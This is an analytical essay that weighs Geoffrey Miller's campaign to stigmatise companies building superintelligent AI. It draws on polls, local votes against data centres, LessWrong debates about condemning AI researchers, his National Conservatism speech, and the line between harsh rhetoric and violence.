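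This is probably the best precedent for Miller's funding chokepoint, since AI companies need enormous amounts of new capital for data centres. But cheaper power was already displacing coal in many countries, so lenders gave up little when they stopped financing it. A bank that refused to finance AI would give up business in one of the world's fastest-growing industries, and a rival would have a strong incentive to lend instead.

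Studies of arms makers support Miller's idea of contagion. Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that an arms company was more likely to sell off arms assets after the media attacked it or its peers. Attacks on close peers had a stronger effect than attacks on distant ones. Sadri, Piazza and colleagues (2023), in *The disparate economic outcomes of stigma*, found that public criticism could also lower arms makers' share prices, depending on whether the critics had the standing to make that particular complaint. Charities and the media, for example, had this effect when they condemned harmful behaviour.

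A weapons factory can keep running after it is sold, though. Similarly, if Google sold DeepMind out of embarrassment, the same researchers could continue their work under an owner who was less easily embarrassed.

Investors can also change their minds. KPA Pension, a Swedish fund with more than two million customers, no longer excludes the whole defence industry. It told IPE, a pension investment magazine, that clients' views had changed since Russia invaded Ukraine. Fear of China could make AI respectable in the same way that fear of Russia made weapons respectable again, and President Trump already cites China as a reason not to slow down.

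### Do Miller's historical examples hold up?

Miller says that bans on human cloning came fairly easily once people found it repugnant. In the United States, stigma may have done even more than he claims, because nobody is known to have cloned a baby there, even though Congress debated a ban in the early 2000s and didn't pass one. But hardly anyone had much to gain from cloning a person. The LessWrong commenter who raised the point about video games called cloning the closest precedent but still a poor one, because cloning needs specialized skills and offers uncertain rewards, whereas every part of the economy uses computing.

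Chemical weapons are a better example of stigma supporting law. In 1899, several powers agreed not to fire shells designed to spread poison gas, but the agreement did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. After the public saw the results, governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925. Iraq still used them in the 1980s, and governments didn't agree on a general ban on making and stockpiling them until 1993. Miller's description, "fairly easy", leaves out the roughly 70 years between the two bans. The taboo also grew out of a catastrophe that most people survived, and humanity might not survive a catastrophe caused by an ASI to learn from it.

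He also claims that activists have badly held back behaviour genetics, intelligence research and his own field by scaring off students and blocking grants. He knows these fields well, but he gave no figures, and behaviour genetics seems an odd example, since geneticists now search the DNA of more than a million people at a time for variants linked to years of schooling. Academic fields depend on universities and public funders, who are sensitive to controversy, while frontier AI companies can fund research with money from customers and private investors.

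Nuclear power has more in common with AI than any of these, because it is expensive, commercially useful and widely feared. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement* examines proposed American reactors between 1970 and 2000. Whether companies pulled out depended on how intense the opposition was, how much media attention it got, and how far the company belonged to the nuclear industry. Stigma seems to have mattered, but rising construction costs also made reactors unattractive, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. A company that wants to build ASI has no similar substitute.

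### Does stigma replace law or support it?

Miller has said both that stigma could reduce the need for good regulation and that it helps make regulation effective. In the 2023 essay, he thought regulation could delay AI "weakly" and social taboo could delay it "strongly". A few months later he told Keller, in *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, that with enough stigma "you might not even need very good regulation." But in the same interview he said that effective regulation is difficult without stigma behind it, and called regulation the "crystallization" of disapproval that the public may already feel. In the essay, he also thought treaties were probably impossible without global stigma.

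The idea that stigma supports law is much more convincing, and tobacco shows how the two can grow together. In 1964 an official US committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and a year later Congress required warnings on cigarette packets. Most of the stigma against smoking developed after that, so law can help create disapproval as well as follow it.

Miller's best argument is that stigma would help with enforcement. Officials have limited time and tend to spend it on rules they think are righteous. He suggested that if they saw AGI development as evil, they could prosecute it under existing laws against reckless endangerment, and ordinary people would report developers as readily as they report human traffickers. This could make algorithm research easier to monitor during a pause, since a disgusted colleague might notice what inspectors miss. But that colleague would need an authority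 to report to and a rule that the developers had broken.

Stigma without law also doesn't restrain people who don't share it. Sun, who spent weeks interviewing people in China, described their attitude to AI as pragmatic: they had little enthusiasm for it but felt it was coming anyway. American disapproval won't make a researcher in Beijing ashamed, but a treaty could still bind that researcher's employer.

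### Did the backlash arrive?

A public backlash against AI came fairly quickly. Miller guessed in 2023 that job losses would provoke one in 5 to 20 years. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The worry crosses party lines, and few people think either party handles AI better. Miller needs the worry to remain bipartisan, because a stigma that only one party accepted would make AI companies heroes to the other.

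The polls are less clear about what people fear. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports from the same poll that about eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. People who want human control may fear extinction, or may just want a person to make the final decision on a loan. *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 CBS News poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and were worried about jobs but optimistic about science.

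*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey closer to Miller's concern, in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This is consistent with the CBS poll, since someone can want AI in general to progress more slowly and also want superintelligence never to be built.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of these votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

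Voters don't seem to have rejected data centres mainly because they feared extinction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) cites utility bills and pollution. In Texas, Democrats campaigned against data centres and won the governorship. A community organizer there says in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) that rural voters resented officials who closed schools while giving billions to data centres. Sun likewise thinks distrust of corporate power drives the backlash more than technical fears do.

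Miller was right that people would turn on AI over everyday harms, but his essay doesn't mention power bills, the harm that brought voters out against data centres. A blocked data centre can't be used to train a dangerous model, whatever the voters' reasons. But because these voters object to the cost of power, a company could win over a town by paying for its own power supply and cutting residents' bills, and then build an ASI there. The measures against data centres also can't restrict ASI without restricting the narrow AI that Miller likes, because both can run in the same buildings.

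Voting against a data centre is also very different from refusing to be friends with the people who use it. Stigma depends on people showing disapproval openly, which they are more likely to do if they expect others to agree. A worried majority that doesn't know it is a majority may therefore keep quiet. To find out whether this is happening, pollsters would have to ask people both what they believe and what they think everyone else believes, then compare the answers. Forty public defeats for data centres have probably made the disapproval more visible, at least in the towns that voted.

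### Has it slowed anything?

There is little sign of the exodus from AI companies that Miller predicted. The employees who signed the July 2026 warning about automated AI research were still working at frontier companies when they signed. Most of the AI researchers Sun interviewed expected so few jobs to be left that they had no idea what career advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, but they kept building AI. Sun attributes their very high salaries to how few people can do the job, which is a simpler explanation than the premium that Schneider and his co-authors found for immoral work.

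Anthropic's customers were also still paying it billions of dollars a quarter, whatever they thought of AI companies. The company released its newest model in the same month as the votes. AI development might have gone even faster without the backlash, but nobody has measured the difference.

Of the chokepoints, legal permission has changed the most. Sun said that between her trips to Washington in February and March 2026, policymakers went from dismissing AI to scrambling for ideas because their constituents were worried. The local votes stop or restrict particular projects, but a company can often build in the next county. A statewide moratorium would be harder to avoid. During her campaign, Gina Hinojosa, now governor-elect of Texas, called for one that would last until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions.

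## Is it right, and is it wise, to condemn people who work at AI companies?

The voters who blocked data centres mostly objected to buildings and power bills, whereas Miller wants people to condemn the individuals who build AI. He argued for this most directly in a 2025 comment on LessWrong, replying to Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who had urged people worried about AI to say so without embarrassment. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, listeners tend to treat the belief as shameful.

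Miller agreed but thought that courage about the facts wasn't enough. He argued that people morally judge other people rather than arms races or game-theory dilemmas. When someone threatens a child, the parents denounce that person and rally others against them, and if they don't, nobody believes the threat was real. Campaigners who accuse AI companies of endangering every child but won't blame anyone who works there therefore look insincere. Miller thought they held back because AI developers seemed like members of their own tribe and were often their friends or housemates.

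He wanted campaigners to denounce the industry's leaders, developers, investors and defenders as "traitors to our species". He included the companies' safety teams, whose work he dismissed as public relations. After a few months of shame and ostracism, these people could redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers and joining the fight against ASI.

Miller exempts people who make narrow AI from condemnation. He has a personal interest in this exemption because he is chief science adviser to Keeper, a matchmaking start-up that uses narrow AI, but the exemption also follows from his view that only general systems threaten extinction. He has said that stigma isn't violence and that he isn't calling for violence.

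In a later exchange, Habryka asked Miller to narrow the target further. Habryka supported stigma against people responsible for building AGI, but not against everyone "associated with" it, a phrase that could cover people trying to stop it. Miller said he largely agreed. Their exchange doesn't settle whether the stigma should cover safety teams, whom Miller had condemned and who would say they are reducing the danger.

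### Should critics condemn the work or the person?

TsviBT, a LessWrong commenter, was willing to call the work evil, and even to call a company's goal evil, but not to call everyone who does the work evil. TsviBT cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the local hooligans to die, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray for an end to sins, not sinners. TsviBT argued that calling someone evil makes it harder for that person to change their mind gradually.

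Miller accepted that he was polarizing people. He said that safety advocates had tried mutual respect for a decade, and some had gone to work at the companies, yet AI's abilities were still advancing faster than safety. He wanted to polarize people while campaigners still had some leverage.

This shows that friendly persuasion hasn't been enough, but not that denunciation would work better. Denunciation also fits badly with Miller's own plan. Whistleblowers have to trust the people they talk to, and offering them a way back makes sense only if they are people who did something wrong and can stop, so his plan already depends on the distinction TsviBT was drawing.

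Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, made a harsher accusation than TsviBT but also avoided the word "evil". He thought most people at big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in human history and were morally responsible for it, and he had protested outside the companies several times. But he thought an evil person would keep doing terrible things in many different settings, and he doubted most AI staff were like that. He also worried about making a mistake because, in his view, anyone who helps ostracize an innocent person owes them more than an apology.

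Miller called this a "gentler" euphemism. He thought that if campaigners refused to say "evil", the public would conclude that they weren't confident in their own judgement. But the phrase "the worst atrocity in human history" doesn't suggest weak conviction. One participant who declined to call most AI staff evil still thought it would probably be reasonable for a body such as the UN to try to imprison nearly all of them. Courts punish people for what they did and don't have to prove that they would behave badly everywhere else. Pace's wording makes the same accusation without the claim about character, for which Miller had little evidence.

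### How much blame do well-meaning employees deserve?

Drake Thomas, who was on Anthropic's pretraining team as of October 2024, defended AI staff. He said in the thread that he worked on making AI more capable because he thought doing so at Anthropic reduced the risk of extinction overall. He put the chance that this was a horrible mistake at around 25%. He thought that most people at AI labs range from ordinary to deeply principled, that they don't believe their work will cause the harm Miller expects, and that taking a job there is a smaller failure of character than working for a tobacco company.

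Another participant replied that people can be responsible for harm they didn't foresee. Someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still has some duty to help its victims. Thomas conceded that it was reasonable to accuse staff at major labs of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious moral failing. He still objected to talking as if they intended the outcome.

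Miller called this special pleading. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, he said, while ASI could kill 8 billion. His comparison holds even if the risk is much lower than he thinks. At a 5% chance of extinction, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, as many as tobacco causes in 50 years. But blame also depends on what people believed and whether they had good reason to believe it. Thomas pointed out that the people who promoted communism in the late 19th century were not unusually evil, though he thinks they would look so if judged by the consequences.

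Negligence doesn't quite fit Thomas, though. In criminal law, a negligent person should have noticed a risk but didn't, while a reckless person noticed it and took it anyway without good reason. Thomas has noticed the risk and even put a number on it, and the frontier AI employees who signed the July 2026 warning have noticed it too. None of them can plead ignorance, so their defence has to be that the risk is worth taking.

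A simple calculation shows what that defence requires. Suppose Thomas's work reduces the risk of extinction by b if he is right and raises it by h if he is wrong. With a 25% chance of being wrong, the work lowers the risk on average only if

0.75 × b > 0.25 × h,

which means that h must be less than three times b. If he would cut the risk by one in a million when right but raise it by five in a million when wrong, he should quit. Nobody in the thread estimated these amounts, and an employee has obvious reasons to guess generously. But if the estimates did favour staying, Miller would be condemning someone for making people safer. He allowed that a few workers might be in this position and that Thomas might be "one of the lucky few".

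People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether working at AI companies is ever justified. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author always advises engineers against joining frontier labs, because the labs' main output is research that brings superhuman machines closer. Carlsmith, by contrast, left the foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic and published an essay explaining why. Miller can reasonably demand that employees justify their work, but he can't assume that none of them could.

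### Would condemnation change anyone's mind?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment and safety at OpenAI, told the thread that he was one of the people Miller's tactic was supposed to deter, and that he doubted it would work. Other participants had argued about whether Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, was evil or merely a careerist. One of them compared Eichmann's careerism to attitudes at AI labs. Barak, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, found this abhorrent and said it didn't make him want to talk to people with such views. He also said that radicals often set their own causes back.

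Miller replied that he wasn't a radical, because every leader of a major AI company agreed with him that the extinction risk was significant. This was an exaggeration, since he had said in the same thread that Sam Altman now downplayed the risk, and another participant said that Mark Zuckerberg promoted superintelligence without mentioning the risk. Miller also didn't answer Barak's main point, that a movement can be right about the danger and still drive away the people it needs. Someone who works on safety inside OpenAI is the sort of person Miller would want as a whistleblower. But Barak is only one person, and he has an interest in discouraging attacks on himself.

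Two studies of how meat eaters react to moral reproach, reported by the psychologists Julia Minson and Benoît Monin in 2012, give Barak some support. In the first, 47% of participants associated negative words with vegetarians, and the words were more negative when participants expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In the second, participants rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them. Neither study tested whether reproach changed what people ate, and people can resent criticism but still act on it.

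Knight Lee, who left a master's degree in mathematics to focus on AI safety, used the same example in the thread. He argued that shaming meat eaters may work if 90% of people are vegetarian. If only 1% are, he said, calling meat eaters evil forces onlookers to choose between the majority and a few angry activists, and the activists lose the standing they need to recruit. He thought campaigners should at least direct their anger at chief executives, who in his view have less moral standing than ordinary researchers. He cited the suffragette Constance Lytton, who described the police and even her prison guards as good people and blamed their leaders.

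Miller answered that most people were already worried about AI but didn't know they were in the majority. Another participant pointed out that most of the public eats meat, whereas only a small group builds ASI, so condemning the builders doesn't accuse the audience. These are good replies, and Lee partly conceded. But a majority can worry about AI without thinking its developers are wicked, and hundreds of millions of people now use the companies' products. Lee also noted that AI scientists and executives are the experts people rely on to judge whether extinction is a serious danger. Miller himself cites their warnings, and fewer people will believe those warnings if he also convinces the public that the experts are villains.

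Research on protest suggests that harsh tactics reduce support for the group that uses them but may help its milder allies. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people read about protests, including ones for animal rights and Black Lives Matter. Participants supported a movement less when its protests were more harmful or disruptive, partly because they identified less with the protesters.

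In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments, with 2,772 participants, on movements that had both a moderate and a radical faction. When the radicals used extreme tactics, the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison and gained support. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization. Something else could have caused both changes, since the researchers couldn't control who heard about the protest.

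If this carries over to AI, Miller's denunciations could make a treaty or stricter liability laws look moderate, but only if the public can tell the factions apart, which is harder when most people have never heard of either. The experiments on factions also involved tactics such as property destruction, which is much more extreme than insulting someone's employer. None of these studies tested Miller's central claim that ostracism would make skilled people leave an industry. Lee said that campaigns against weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels had targeted companies and politicians rather than researchers. If so, Miller's strategy is largely untested.

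### What did Miller tell the National Conservatism conference?

In September 2025 Miller spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff. He published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He argued that ASI would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion, and he spent most of the speech on the last four because he found that many people dismissed the risk of extinction.

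He adapted each argument to his audience. He said ASI tutors would teach children the values of "Bay Area leftist" developers. He compared ASIs to immigrants who never assimilate and can copy themselves by the billion, and said they would take people's jobs and leave every family dependent on welfare. He also argued that AI companions would put young people off marriage and that the industry would worship ASI as a "sand-god". He called for a global shutdown, backed by strict regulations and treaties, and for a campaign to brand the people building ASI as traitors to their species and country and "apostates to our faith".

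The Verge reported that Miller had called on populists to wage "a literal holy war" on AI developers. That phrase doesn't appear in his published text, although the text does use the word "apostates," which comes close. Excerpts from the Verge article in Remmelt's LessWrong post, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, also describe Miller taking the microphone to berate Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, and telling him that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatives.

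Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong commenter, had expected to like the speech because he wanted conservatives to join the effort on AI safety. But Miller listed rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among the people with a quasi-religious faith in ASI. Sotala thought this would lead the audience to discount many of the people who best understood the technical risks. Miller does undercut his own case by citing AI safety experts' estimates of the extinction risk and then attacking a community that many of them belong to.

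Sotala also disputed Miller's claim that the big AI companies want users to have their most intimate relationships with AIs. He said that when OpenAI released a less emotionally expressive model, it had seemed surprised by how attached people were to an older one, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were trained to refuse sexual role-play. He conceded that the description fitted xAI's Grok to some extent, and later added Meta. Miller had already said he chose arguments to suit the audience, and that with liberals he might talk about inequality instead. Sotala thought that was sensible, but he didn't think the argument about intimate relationships was true.

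A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Miller shared the audience's fears of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller said he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic, because a simulated universe might have godlike creators. He also supported some genetic screening of embryos. An agnostic who calls other people apostates from "our faith" is pretending to hold a belief he doesn't. Religious listeners who learned this could reasonably wonder what else he had said for effect.

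### Can campaigners rely on allies on the right?

Some LessWrong commenters were happy to work with anyone who wanted to stop AGI, for whatever reason. One compared this to America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The commenter dr_s thought national conservatives would be unreliable allies, because many of their complaints were about chatbots with liberal politics. In his view, a company could satisfy them by releasing a conservative chatbot, without reducing the risk of extinction. He also thought the movement was more loyal to Trump than to any principle, so its opposition to AI would collapse if Trump endorsed the technology.

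Miller asked dr_s how many Trump supporters he had talked to about AI safety. That was a fair question, and The Verge's report counts against the strongest version of dr_s's claim. Although Trump had already backed Stargate, a huge data-centre project, nearly all the speakers in the report were still deeply suspicious of the technology industry. But they didn't win Trump over, and in November 2026 he was still rejecting global regulation of AI.

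Another commenter raised the deeper objection that some nationalists want the United States to leave the United Nations and so seem unlikely to campaign for global control of computing power. Miller's plan needs a treaty with China that inspectors can enforce. National conservatives could help stop an American data centre while opposing the international agreement that would keep a Chinese one from replacing it.

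Partisan language could also lead people on the left to defend AI. Sotala warned that this might happen if conservatives treated AI as a leftist, globalist project. Miller said he wanted to avoid this and agreed that AI safety shouldn't belong to either party. But he had closed a speech to officials of the governing party by calling AI developers "our political enemies", and he put the full text online, where liberals could read it too.

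### Where does harsh language become dangerous?

Habryka said that Miller was too aggressive even by the standards of X, formerly Twitter. Miller answered that X was for "influence, persuasion, and impact", and that biologists used "aggression" to mean physical violence. They were arguing just after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and Miller said he would not accept anyone confusing harsh posts with a shooting. Habryka replied, correctly, that biologists also use "aggression" for threats and intimidation.

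Habryka had accused Miller of calling for violence, but he found no clear example in a short search and apologized in case he was wrong. Another participant also searched and mostly found Miller speaking against violence. Habryka then argued that some of Miller's posts from 2024 had blurred the line between words and violence. By the same logic, he said, Miller's descriptions of AI labs as an existential threat would count as incitement. Habryka didn't accept that logic, but Miller can't apply it only to his opponents.

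Threats against AI companies have since become a practical concern. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026, police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, condemned the attack.

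These cases don't show that Miller's words, or anyone else's, caused violence. A person who believes that a company will soon kill everyone may become desperate without hearing the word "traitor". Pace's "atrocity" could inflame such a person as easily as Miller's "evil", so choosing the more accurate word doesn't remove the danger. But "traitor" suggests a punishment, and treason can carry the death penalty under American law. Miller also told his audience to shut down ASI development "with extreme prejudice", a phrase best known as a euphemism for killing someone, though he was talking about the technology.

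Campaigners can lower the risk by rejecting violence in the same speech that condemns the industry. Miller's published text never rejects violence. In a LessWrong debate about whether to delete comments that favour violence, one participant argued for leaving them up with the replies. This person said that the arguments against violence were strong, and that visible censorship might convince readers that the community secretly sympathized with violence.
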